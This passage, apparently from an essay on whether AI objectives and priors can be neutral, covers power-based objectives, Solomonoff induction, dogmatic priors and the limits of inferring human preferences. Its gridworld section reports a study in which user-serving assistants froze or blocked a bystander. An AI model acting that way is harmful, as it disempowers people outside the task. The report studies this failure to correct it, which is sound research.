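| *ζ* | Reliable options count for more |
| *ξ* | The least powerful people get more protection |
| *γ_r* | Power in the distant future counts for more |
| *η* | Power stays more even over time |
| *ρ* | The robot tries harder to reduce uncertainty |
| *β_r* | The robot chooses the highest-scoring action more consistently |

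An example with *ξ* = 3 shows how much *ξ* matters. If eight people have 1 bit each, each contributes 2⁻³ = 1/8, so the sum is 1 and *P* = 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person contributes 2⁰ = 1, and the other seven still contribute something, even if each of them gets a million bits. The sum is therefore greater than 1 and *P* is below 0, so no gain to the other seven can make up for the loss.

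With eight others instead of seven, the loss becomes acceptable if each of them rises above 2 bits. If *ξ* is 1, it is enough for two others to rise above 2 bits. In general, gains to *k* others who start at 1 bit cannot offset one person's fall from 1 bit to 0 if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. The same limit applies higher up the scale, for example when one person falls from 20 bits to 19 and the others start at 20.

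Heitzig and Potham admit that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. Many people would agree that nobody should lose their last real choice so that others can have more. But people who believe that parents, elders or religious leaders ought to have far more power than others would see *ξ* = 3 as taking a side against them, as would people who care only about the total number of bits.

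### Who counts as a person

Heitzig and Potham also warn that, in very large settings, their approach is likely to face the same problems as theories of welfare about population ethics and who counts as human. The thousand-year planner shows how serious these problems could be. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone has 20 bits of power under the small plan and 19.9 under the large one, and that *ξ* = 3. The table gives the value of *P* for three different lists of people.

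| People on the list | Small plan | Large plan |
|---|---|---|
| The ten billion alive now | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| Everyone who exists under the plan | 26.8 | 24.2 |
| All fifty billion, with 0 bits for anyone never born | −35.2 | 24.2 |

The first list has the same effect as the person-affecting view, since newcomers matter only if they change the power of people already alive. The second list counts each new person as a loss. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires that adding an all-powerful person leave *P* unchanged, so adding anyone less powerful must lower it. The forty billion newcomers would reduce *P* by 2.3 bits even if nobody lost any power. The third list makes creating them overwhelmingly important.

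A designer could avoid the second result by averaging over people instead of summing over them, but she would have to give up that axiom. She could not choose among the lists by being neutral about people's goals, because the choice doesn't depend on those goals.

### When helping one person disempowers another

Many AI assistants work for one user in a space that others share. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how an assistant that learns to help only its user affects a bystander. The tests used five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, which moved once they reached it, and the assistant could move boxes out of their way or into it.

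The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They estimated empowerment by how much a person's next move affected where that person would be after three steps. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment with it than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often each type of assistant did this in 100 random layouts.

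| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. In another, it never freed a bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the other assistants expected the bystander to move at random and had less reason to stop it.

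These percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for homes or offices, because the grids are tiny and the program that generated them put boxes next to the user at the start while keeping the other boxes off the bystander's path. Still, the assistants had no reason to harm anyone, and they often did so just because their objective did not include the bystander's empowerment. So an assistant can be neutral between all of its user's possible goals and still favour the user over everyone else.

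To avoid disempowering the bystander, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and tested them on 110 further layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also led the bystander to reach more goals and the user to reach fewer.

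The researchers weighted the two people equally and note there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give priority to whichever person had less power, and *ξ* would determine how much. Both approaches involve a choice about priority, and someone who has paid for an assistant may think it should put them first.

### Stated parameters or inferred preferences

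A defender of Heitzig and Potham's approach can accept all this and argue that the approach is still less partisan than inferring what people want. An AI system that learns goals from behaviour will serve the goals people already pursue. Someone who has given up hope of an education may never act as if they wanted one, so the system may not help them get one. If education is on the list of possible goals, Heitzig and Potham's robot still has a reason to make it available.

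The defence is also right that stated parameters are easier to challenge. A critic who thinks *ξ* = 3 is too high can work out what would happen with *ξ* = 1 and argue for the change. A system that infers preferences also has to make trade-offs between people, but these may depend on whose behaviour it observed and how it interpreted their mistakes. Yang and colleagues' results give the defence some support, since bystanders fared much worse when a powerful assistant inferred the user's goal. But with the two weaker types of assistant, the difference between the objectives was not statistically significant.

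A broad list of goals may depend on people's preferences more than it seems to, though. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. This avoids collecting data about any particular person, but common goals would probably appear in more versions than rare ones, so the formula would give them more influence.

The defence is therefore strongest for personal aims, such as where to live or what to study, which most people would agree belong on the list of goals. The robot can treat those aims equally, even if the results favour some over others. The defence is much weaker for population ethics, because changing the list of people could reverse the planner's decision even if *ξ* and the list of goals stayed the same.

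Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle course, in which the robot starts out not knowing people's goals and gradually learns them. The robot would replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely each goal is, and update the weights as it observed people. Counting every goal equally would amount to assuming that all the goals on the list are equally likely and never updating that assumption.

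## Priors and simplicity: what a learner assumes before any evidence

A planner that learns what people want has to start from some probabilities. If it treated every possible hypothesis as equally likely, it would never learn anything. A designer who hopes that evidence will settle everything might choose this prior because it seems to favour nothing.

### Why no learner starts empty

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show why with a small puzzle. A hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. You observe that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and you want to know what it does to 0. There are 19¹⁶ rules that fit these observations, and each of the 19 answers for 0 comes from 19¹⁵ of them. If you started by treating all rules as equally likely, you still give each answer a probability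 of 1/19, as you did before you saw anything.

With *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observations, *k*^(*n* − *m*) rules fit the data. For any new input, *k*^(*n* − *m* − 1) of these rules give each possible answer.

The rule most people would guess, which leaves every number unchanged, fits the observations. The rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) fits them equally well, if we count round a clock with 19 hours, but it turns 0 into 9. To prefer the first rule, a learner needs an assumption that did not come from the data. Results known as no-free-lunch theorems make this point more generally. Roughly, no learner beats chance on average over all possible rules, so a learner that does well on some rules must do badly on others.

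Past experience can't supply the missing assumption by itself. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting to a series of puzzles, and find that solving the early ones gives no information about the next if every series is equally likely. They also imagine a population of creatures that are each born with one rule and die if it gives a wrong answer. If every rule was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive tests on 4, 8 and 11 will pass a fourth test. So Yudkowsky's argument that natural selection eliminated brains that were hopeless at prediction works only if useful rules were already more common than most in the starting population.

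In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald qualify the sceptical conclusion. They point out that the theorems treat a learning method as something that works from data alone, whereas many standard methods also require the user to supply a model, meaning a set of hypotheses to consider. One can often prove that such a method will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its model, so some methods are better than others. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the theorems depend on how we define success, and that a weak enough definition allows a free lunch. The planner's designer could therefore justify her learning method relative to a list of hypotheses about what people want, but she would still have to choose the list.

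### Green and grue

The usual assumption is that simpler hypotheses are more likely. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much simplicity depends on language. To adapt his example, something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined in 2100 or later.

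"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" to English speakers because its definition mentions a date. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is the same as "grue" with green and blue swapped, would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own solution was to favour words that people have often used in past predictions, which makes the choice depend on the history of a language.

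Which of the two views of population is simpler also depends on the planner's vocabulary. If "people" means everyone who will ever live, "maximise people's total welfare" expresses the addition view, and the person-affecting view needs an extra clause to leave out people the planner might create. If "people" means only those who will exist anyway, the same sentence expresses the person-affecting view, and the addition view needs the extra clause. A planner that prefers short statements will therefore lean towards whichever view its definition of "people" makes shorter.

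### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, works as follows:

1. Choose a reference machine. This is a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer if it has the right instructions.
2. Consider every program for this machine, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Give a program of length *ℓ* a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin *ℓ* times.
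3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the data so far.
4. Predict the next symbol by comparing the weights of the remaining programs.

In symbols, let *M*(*x*) be the sum of 2^(−*ℓ*(*s*)) over all programs *s* whose output begins with *x*. (To avoid double counting, a program is left out if a shorter initial part of it already prints *x*.) The probability that the next symbol after *x* is 1 is then

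*M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*)

Suppose the data are 1111 and only two programs fit. A 5-bit program prints 1s forever, and an 8-bit program prints four 1s followed by 0s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the first has eight times the weight of the second, and the next symbol is 1 with probability 8/9.

This method learns from data, and it gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer can represent. It also comes with a guarantee. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that some hypothesis gives the data, and let *K* be the number of bits needed to specify this hypothesis on the reference machine. Then *M*(*x*) is at least 2^(−*K*) × *P*(*x*), and taking logarithms gives

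−log₂ *M*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *P*(*x*) + *K*

The two logarithms measure, in bits, how badly the method and the hypothesis predicted the data. The method's total loss therefore exceeds the hypothesis's by at most *K* bits, however much data arrives. A hypothesis with a small *K* still starts well ahead of one with a large *K*, and *K* depends on the reference machine. The method is therefore not neutral between hypotheses at the start, though a designer might see a kind of neutrality in giving every computable hypothesis a fair chance.

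### Two machines, two sets of odds

The invariance theorem limits this dependence. The length of the shortest program for *h* on machine *U* is its Kolmogorov complexity, *K_U*(*h*). For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every *h*,

|*K_U*(*h*) − *K_V*(*h*)| ≤ *c*

The theorem holds because each machine can run an interpreter for the other. If a 300-bit interpreter lets *U* run *V*'s programs, then *U* can produce any output *V* can, using a program at most 300 bits longer than *V*'s.

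Suppose the planner wants to learn how living people judge plans. Hypothesis A is that they follow the addition view, and hypothesis B is that they follow the person-affecting view. The table gives invented program lengths on two reference machines.

| Reference machine | Length of A | Length of B | Prior odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 bits | 14 bits | 16 to 1 |
| Machine 2 | 15 bits | 9 bits | 1 to 64 |

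Each hypothesis changes length by only 5 bits between the machines, but the odds change by a factor of 16 × 64 = 1,024. In general, the odds can change by a factor of up to 4^*c*, because one hypothesis can get *c* bits longer while the other gets *c* bits shorter. In this example *c* is 5, and 4⁵ = 1,024.

Evidence can make up for this. If each answer to a survey is twice as likely under A as under B, a planner using Machine 2 reaches even odds after six answers. After ten, the likelihood ratio is 1,024, and this planner's odds are 16 to 1 in favor of A, the same odds a planner using Machine 1 started with. By then the Machine 1 planner's odds are 16,384 to 1. Each answer doubles both planners' odds, so they will always differ by a factor of 1,024, but the difference soon stops mattering. After ten answers, one planner is 94% sure of A, and the other is over 99.99% sure.

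The invariance theorem gives a much weaker guarantee when *c* is large. An interpreter for a practical programming language is far longer than 5 bits, and even *c* = 200 would allow the odds to differ by a factor of about 10¹²⁰. Sterkenburg also points out that it matters whether the machines or the sequence are chosen first. If someone fixes two machines and then looks at longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol approaches zero. But if they fix the sequence first, they can find two machines for which its complexity differs by any amount. And if evidence never bears on a hypothesis, its prior odds stay the same.

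### A prior that enforces a policy

An agent that acts on its predictions may never collect the evidence that would correct its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which predicts with a universal prior (the kind Solomonoff induction uses) and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They show that for any policy a computer could carry out, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it.

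A "dogmatic prior" gives most of its weight to worlds that behave normally while the agent follows a particular policy but give it no reward ever again if it departs from that policy. The agent will keep following the policy if it has done so until now and if the reward it can expect from continuing, as judged by an ordinary universal prior, stays above some threshold *ε*. Whoever picks the prior can make *ε* as small as they like, as long as it is above zero. If the expected reward falls below *ε*, the agent has little to lose and may depart from the policy.

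Suppose the planner's reward is total welfare, but its prior assigns a 90% probability that any step towards expansion would destroy all welfare. It values the large plan at no more than 10% of 3,180 billion, or 318 billion, so it chooses the small plan, which is worth 800 billion. Its objective follows the addition view, but it acts as someone who held the person-affecting view would. Since it never takes a step towards expansion, it never gets evidence that its prior is wrong.

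Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, summarises Leike and Hutter as showing that any policy in any environment can be optimal on some reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues report that Leike and Hutter's paper also shows that universal priors can distribute probability in any way over sequences of a given finite length. Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior by accident, and a designer who noticed one could reject it, but she would need a reason other than universality, because dogmatic priors are as universal as any others.

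### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 suggests that any equally general method would have the same limit. Putnam, who was criticising Rudolf Carnap's work on induction, wanted an inductive method that a computer could carry out and that would eventually detect every pattern a computer could generate. He proved that no method can do both.

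Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which builds a sequence of 0s and 1s from any predictor that a computer can run. The first symbol is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above 50%, and 1 otherwise. Every later symbol follows the same rule. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 50%.

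Solomonoff induction meets Putnam's first condition but not the second. The mathematician Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, used a weaker form of computability, which requires only that a computer can approximate a quantity from below with ever better estimates. The universal prior is computable in this weaker sense, but Sterkenburg uses a similar argument to show that the predictions made from it are not. In practice, anyone making a prediction must stop improving the estimate at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which will fail on some sequence.

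A learner can reasonably assume that the world is unlikely to produce a sequence designed to fool one particular predictor, but it makes this assumption before seeing any evidence. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prior, and that every learner we can build relies on restrictive assumptions. He thinks designers should study these assumptions instead of trying to approximate an ideal learner that has none.

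A preference for simplicity does not make a learner neutral either. For any prior, someone can invent a language in which an outcome with probability *p* has a description of about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so more likely outcomes have shorter descriptions. Every prior is therefore a preference for simplicity in some language. Sterkenburg similarly argues that any computable learning method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on a suitably chosen reference machine.

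### A prior over machines

If the designer can't decide on a reference machine, she could give some weight to each one. Young calls this hierarchical Solomonoff induction. Let *H*(*U*) be the weight on machine *U* and *P_U*(*x*) the probability that its universal prior gives to *x*. The combined probability is

the sum over all *U* of *H*(*U*) × *P_U*(*x*)

After data arrive, the method multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that the machine gave those data, so machines that predicted well gain influence relative to the others. Young proves that if some computable process generates the data, then as the data set grows, the method's average error approaches that of a predictor that knows the process.

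Young also proves that mixtures of universal priors form exactly the same class as universal priors. Whatever weights the designer gives the machines, some single machine's universal prior makes the same predictions. This ends one kind of regress, because a further prior over sets of weights would only produce another member of the same class, so the designer gains nothing by adding one.

The theorem does not make the choice neutral, though, because two classes can have the same members even if those members differ greatly from one another. If the designer gives Machine 1 and Machine 2 equal weight, the mixture gives A a prior weight of ½ × (2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹⁵) and B ½ × (2⁻¹⁴ + 2⁻⁹), so the odds of A to B are 1 to 2. If she gives Machine 1 a weight of 90%, the odds are about 3.5 to 1. To make them even, she would have to give it about 68%. The weights on machines matter in the same way as the weights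 on moral theories in a mixture. Young acknowledges that the hierarchical method depends on its weights just as the ordinary one depends on its machine.

### Agreeing on one machine

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to fix one reference machine and give it access to all the information its designers have, including every programming language they know. A hypothesis that is short in any of these languages is then short for the machine too, since its program only needs to point to the right language. They judge simplicity by how easily someone in the designers' position could reach a hypothesis, and no longer look for an absolute measure.

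They prove that another predictor can do much better than this one only if its code contains information about the data that the designers didn't have. A program that already contained next year's sports results would win, for example, but nobody could have written it. This is a good answer to the worry that a designer might pick the wrong machine for making predictions, because no method she could realistically have used would have done much better.

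This answer is weaker for a designer who wants to be neutral between A and B. Suppose a program needs a 3-bit address to reach the language of either Machine 1 or Machine 2. The odds of A to B are then 1 to 2, as in the equal mixture. If the first language has a 2-bit address and the second a 5-bit address, the odds are about 3.2 to 1 in favour of A. Giving a language a shorter address has the same effect as giving its machine more weight. Ebtekar and colleagues recognise that an engineer decides what information an AI system can reach, so she would also decide the address lengths.

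People could still agree on one reference machine by convention, as they agree on units of length. Everyone could then check the planner's prior, and no company could quietly replace it with one that suited its own views. But changing the reference machine can change which hypothesis is more likely, while converting metres to feet doesn't change which of two roads is longer. People who expected the convention to put them at a disadvantage would have a reason to oppose it.

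### Results that hold for every machine

Another response is to rely only on claims that are true whichever machine someone picks. Algorithmic Idealism, a theory described in McQueen and Müller's *Realism about the external world* (2026), takes this approach. It holds that the physical world emerges from the experiences of observers, and it uses a universal prior to predict what an observer will probably experience next. Its supporters fix one universal machine, but count a result as a prediction of the theory only if every other universal machine would have given the same result.

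They defend this by noting how close universal priors are to one another. For any two machines *U* and *V*, there are positive constants *c* and *C* such that, for every sequence *x*,

*c* × *M_U*(*x*) ≤ *M_V*(*x*) ≤ *C* × *M_U*(*x*)

The ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors assign to the same data can be enormous, but it has a limit. There is no such limit for two coins with even slightly different biases. If one coin is fair and the other lands heads 51% of the time, the second is about 400 million times as likely to produce a thousand heads in a row, and the ratio keeps growing with more heads.

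Some substantial results hold for every machine. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict both their own actions and their environment. They admit that a Solomonoff prior only replaces an arbitrary choice of prior with one of machine and encoding. But they prove that, on every machine, the prior treats the agent's behaviour and its environment as connected, so an agent can learn something about similar agents from its own choices.

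Another of their theorems depends on the machine. Meulemans and colleagues use Leike and Hutter's idea of dogmatic beliefs to construct a case in which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never settles on the policy that is best according to its own beliefs. A designer would therefore have to check whether each guarantee she relied on still held on other machines.

The rule would also keep the planner from favouring A or B before it had any evidence. Both have some probability on every machine, and enough evidence could make either one likely, but which is more likely at the start depends on the machine. A planner limited to claims that hold for every machine would have no odds to use if it had to act before the survey was finished.

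### Bounds for trained predictors

Working AI systems learn by training and at best approximate an ideal mixture of hypotheses. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the ideal method's guarantee survives this. Let *η* be the gap in bits between the trained predictor and the ideal mixture, measured by how much worse the trained one expects to predict on data drawn from the mixture. Let *w* be the prior weight of the process that actually generates the data. They prove that the trained predictor's total squared error is at most about

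1.1 × (log₂(1/*w*) + *η*/*w*)

For the ideal mixture, *η* is zero, and the limit is about 0.7 × log₂(1/*w*). The table gives both limits for hypothesis A, with *w* = 2⁻¹⁰ on Machine 1, *w* = 2⁻¹⁵ on Machine 2, and *η* = 0.01.

| Predictor | Limit on Machine 1 | Limit on Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal mixture | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| Trained predictor | 22 | 376 |

Changing the machine barely affects the ideal method's guarantee but greatly affects the trained predictor's. Both guarantees are upper limits, and a trained predictor may do much better than its own. But Li and Teng prove that the *η*/*w* term is unavoidable in the worst case, so a small training error can seriously affect hypotheses that started with little weight.

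The average case is much better. If the test cases occur as often as the training prior implies, imperfect training adds at most about 0.7*η* to the average error, or 0.007 in this example. If they follow the weights of another machine, the added error is at most of the order of *c* + 4^*c* × *η*. This bound doesn't grow with the amount of data, but 4^*c*, the same factor by which the odds of A and B could differ, can be huge. A learner could therefore score well on average and still make poor predictions about people whose values were unlikely under the training prior.

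Li and Teng suggest correcting this by adding training examples of important but rare cases. If such cases make up a fraction *λ* of the training data, the guarantee for them depends on *λ*, however rare they were under the original prior. The planner's designer could give equal shares of the training data to people who hold the addition view and people who hold the person-affecting view. This would be close to what Patten calls neutrality of treatment, at least between those two groups. The designer would still have to decide what share to give people who think it is wrong to create anyone at all.

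## Values and philosophical hypotheses that evidence cannot settle

Enough shared evidence can bring planners with different priors to the same conclusion. In the survey of how living people judge plans, for example, two planners with very different starting odds were both confident of the same answer after ten replies. But a survey can show only what people think about population, and they may be mistaken.

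### What the merging theorem guarantees

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known version of this reassurance in 1962. Two forecasters have different priors, *P* and *Q*, over an endless sequence of observations. They watch the same sequence and update their probabilities in the standard way. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the theorem has one condition, which is that *Q* gives zero probability to every event to which *P* gives zero. If so, then with probability 1 according to *Q*,

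the largest value of |*P*(*E*, given the data) − *Q*(*E*, given the data)| approaches 0

where *E* can be any event in the rest of the sequence. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both forecasters are certain that their forecasts will come together. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this as agreeing on what events are possible.

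Two planners can fail this condition even if both accept that any finite run of survey replies could happen. Suppose one is certain that each reply has a 50% chance of favouring the addition view, and the other is certain that the chance is 60%. They will forecast 50% and 60% forever, because each rules out the other's long-run average. If the first planner gave the 60% figure even a 1% chance, and that figure was correct, it would typically consider the two figures equally likely after about 230 replies.

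Even when the condition holds, the theorem covers only predictions of what the forecasters will observe. For two hypotheses *A* and *B*, the rule for updating is

new odds of *A* to *B* = old odds × *P*(data, given *A*) / *P*(data, given *B*)

If both hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, the fraction is always 1 and the odds never change. One planner might be 90% sure that the addition view is correct and another only 10% sure, but their forecasts would agree from the first day, so there would be no difference between forecasts for the theorem to remove.

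Someone who believes in objective moral truths might reply that people tend to discover them, so growing support for the addition view would be evidence for it and the fraction would differ from 1. But this reply depends on moral truths influencing what people come to believe, which is also contested.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on how reliably a decision-maker can choose when the evidence fits more than one possible world. Suppose a small plan is right in one world, a large plan is right in another, and both worlds produce the same records. A planner that chooses the small plan with probability 0.7 will do so in both worlds, so it has at most a 0.3 chance of being right in the second. Whatever method the planner uses, its chance of error is at least one half in at least one of the two worlds, and more records of the same kind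 won't help. Reliable statements of preference, experiments or justified restrictions on the possible worlds could help if they distinguish the two worlds.

### Separating goals from mistakes

An AI system can't learn what a person wants just by watching her, although her wants seem more like ordinary facts. People make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish those mistakes from their goals.

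They describe a person using two functions. A reward function *R* scores her possible actions by what she wants. A decision method *p* turns any reward function into a policy *π*, which gives her action in every situation. (They call *p* a planner, but it has nothing to do with the thousand-year planner.) A pair fits her behaviour if

*p*(*R*) = *π*

For every reward function *R*, some method *p* of choosing actions fits a person's behavior *π*, because *p* could ignore *R* and always produce *π*. So even a system that could predict everything the person would ever do could not rule out any goal.

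Suppose a voter called Maria prefers the small plan to the large one in one referendum. In another, she prefers the small plan to the disastrous one, which leaves everyone at 10. The table gives three explanations for her preferences.

| Explanation | Small plan | Large plan | Disastrous plan | How Maria decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants existing people to do well | 80 | 78 | 10 | Picks the higher score |
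| Anti-rational, wants them to do badly | −80 | −78 | −10 | Picks the lower score |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list of votes |

If the list covers every ballot she could face, the three explanations always predict the same votes. But a system meant to help Maria has to pursue her goal, not copy her votes. If she is rational, it should choose the small plan. If she is anti-rational, it should choose the disastrous plan, which scores highest by her own standard. If she has no goal, it can choose any plan.

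Suppose the system gives the rational explanation a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. The expected scores are then 77.6 for the small plan, 75.7 for the large one and 9.7 for the disastrous one. If the system had started with more weight on the anti-rational explanation than on the rational one, it would choose the disastrous plan, and no vote by Maria could change that choice.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended goal

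The anti-rational explanation looks contrived, so a preference for simplicity might seem to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. Any pair that fits a policy contains enough information to produce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. And a short program can turn the policy into any of three contrived pairs:

- a person with no goal, whose method always follows the policy
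- a person who gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward
- the same person with the rewards reversed, who always takes the lowest

These are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing both parts of the pair people would consider reasonable also adds very little complexity, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a person's goal from its opposite.

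However, a small difference in length can greatly change a prior. If reversing a pair took 10 extra bits, Solomonoff's prior would give the original 1,024 times as much weight. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" programming language in which such steps are short, and acknowledge that their claim fails in some languages. A simplicity prior could therefore favour the intended goal, but only because the designer had chosen a suitable reference machine.

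They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the contrived ones. A reasonable pair has to record how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. An account of this "anchoring" bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple way to derive the reasonable pair from behaviour.

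These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that anything simpler produces the same behaviour. The shortest program for human behaviour might consist of goals and a biased way of pursuing them. A critic could also point out that physicists successfully use simplicity to choose between theories, even though contrived pairs of natural laws and initial conditions also fit the history of the universe. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists can often use any theory that predicts correctly, but a system meant to help Maria has to identify which part of her behaviour reflects her goals.

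### What extra assumptions can recover

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's mistakes.

A common assumption is that people choose almost optimally. Even this doesn't reveal the whole reward function, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. For any function *h* of the state of the world, behaviour is the same under *r* and under

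*r′*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* × E[*h*(next state)] − *h*(*s*)

where *β* is the weight on the next period. The added terms work like a deposit that a person receives on entering a state and repays on leaving it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the gap by counting. With ten states and three actions there are 30 unknown rewards, but behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers. One more assumption per state closes the gap, such as giving doing nothing a reward of zero. If that assumption is wrong, the system may still predict people well in familiar conditions but misjudge what they would want in a world where actions have different effects.

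With weaker assumptions about how a person behaves, an observer can infer less about that person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what they want, and whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can discover only this person's preferred action in each state. The paper obtains guarantees about the full reward function by assuming people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning the chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. It also notes that this model doesn't capture the limits of human rationality.

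Designers could ask people to compare plans instead. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of choosing one option over another as

*η* + *β*Δ

Here Δ is how much better the option would seem after full deliberation, *β* is how much attention people pay to the difference, and *η* is the default tendency to choose that option. If 75% of people choose the small plan, the log odds are about 1.1. With no default tendency (*η* = 0), this fits a modest preference with full attention (Δ = 1.1, *β* = 1) or a strong preference that people barely notice (Δ = 11, *β* = 0.1). It also fits a preference for the large plan (Δ = −1.1, *β* = 1) if the default tendency towards the small one is 2.2. Xing proves that no prior or number of further comparisons can separate these explanations without additional restrictions.

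Response times supply some of the missing information. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The experimenters could check what a slow answer meant because they knew the correct angles. But a slow answer to a question about population might mean that someone is torn between the two views, or just that the question was hard to read.

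Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, suggests giving the system a few labelled examples, such as anchoring labelled as a bias. Ideally, the system would learn what the labels mean and then learn more from psychology books and fiction. But he worries that biases and preferences may be too entangled for this to work, since anchoring is formally very similar to a taste. In a comment, Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of, assuming that the same preferences underlie both but some of the biases differ.

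Looking inside the decision-maker might also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Someone could tell from her algorithm which estimate she used, but only if they already knew what its variables stood for. That is much harder to establish in a human brain.

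### One's own place among observers

Answers to questions about one's place among observers can also depend on a prior that evidence doesn't settle. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin, creates one person if it lands heads and ten if it lands tails, and puts each in an identical closed room. You wake up in one of these rooms and know how the machine works. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

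One answer relies on the self-sampling assumption, which tells you to reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers that actually exist. If the group is the people in the rooms, you were bound to find yourself in a room either way, so the probability of heads is still 1/2. The rival self-indication assumption treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Its prior weights are

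ordinary probability × number of observers who might be you

Tails therefore gets ten times the weight of heads, and the probability of heads is 1/11.

Repeating the experiment wouldn't settle the dispute. A thousand tosses would produce about 500 people after heads and 5,000 after tails. Both sides agree that about half the tosses would land heads and that about one person in eleven would wake after heads. They disagree about which of these frequencies your belief that the coin landed heads should match.

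Both assumptions have awkward consequences. Nick Bostrom imagines two theories of the universe that fit the physicists' data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. Someone who accepted self-indication would be almost certain of the theory with more observers before the physicists ran the experiment to decide between them. Under self-sampling, the answer depends on who counts as a member of the group. If 90 people outside the rooms also count, a random member has a 1/91 chance of being in a room after heads and a 10/100 chance after tails. Waking in a room then lowers the probability of heads to about 10%.

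### Whether every assumption is a value judgment

Some philosophers infer that all learning algorithms depend on social or ethical values, because data alone never settle a conclusion. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Gabbrielle Johnson argues for this in detail. Engineers have to add rules of inference, and a defender of value-free algorithms would allow only rules that aim at truth, such as a preference for simplicity. Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to argue that nobody can cleanly separate these rules from other values.

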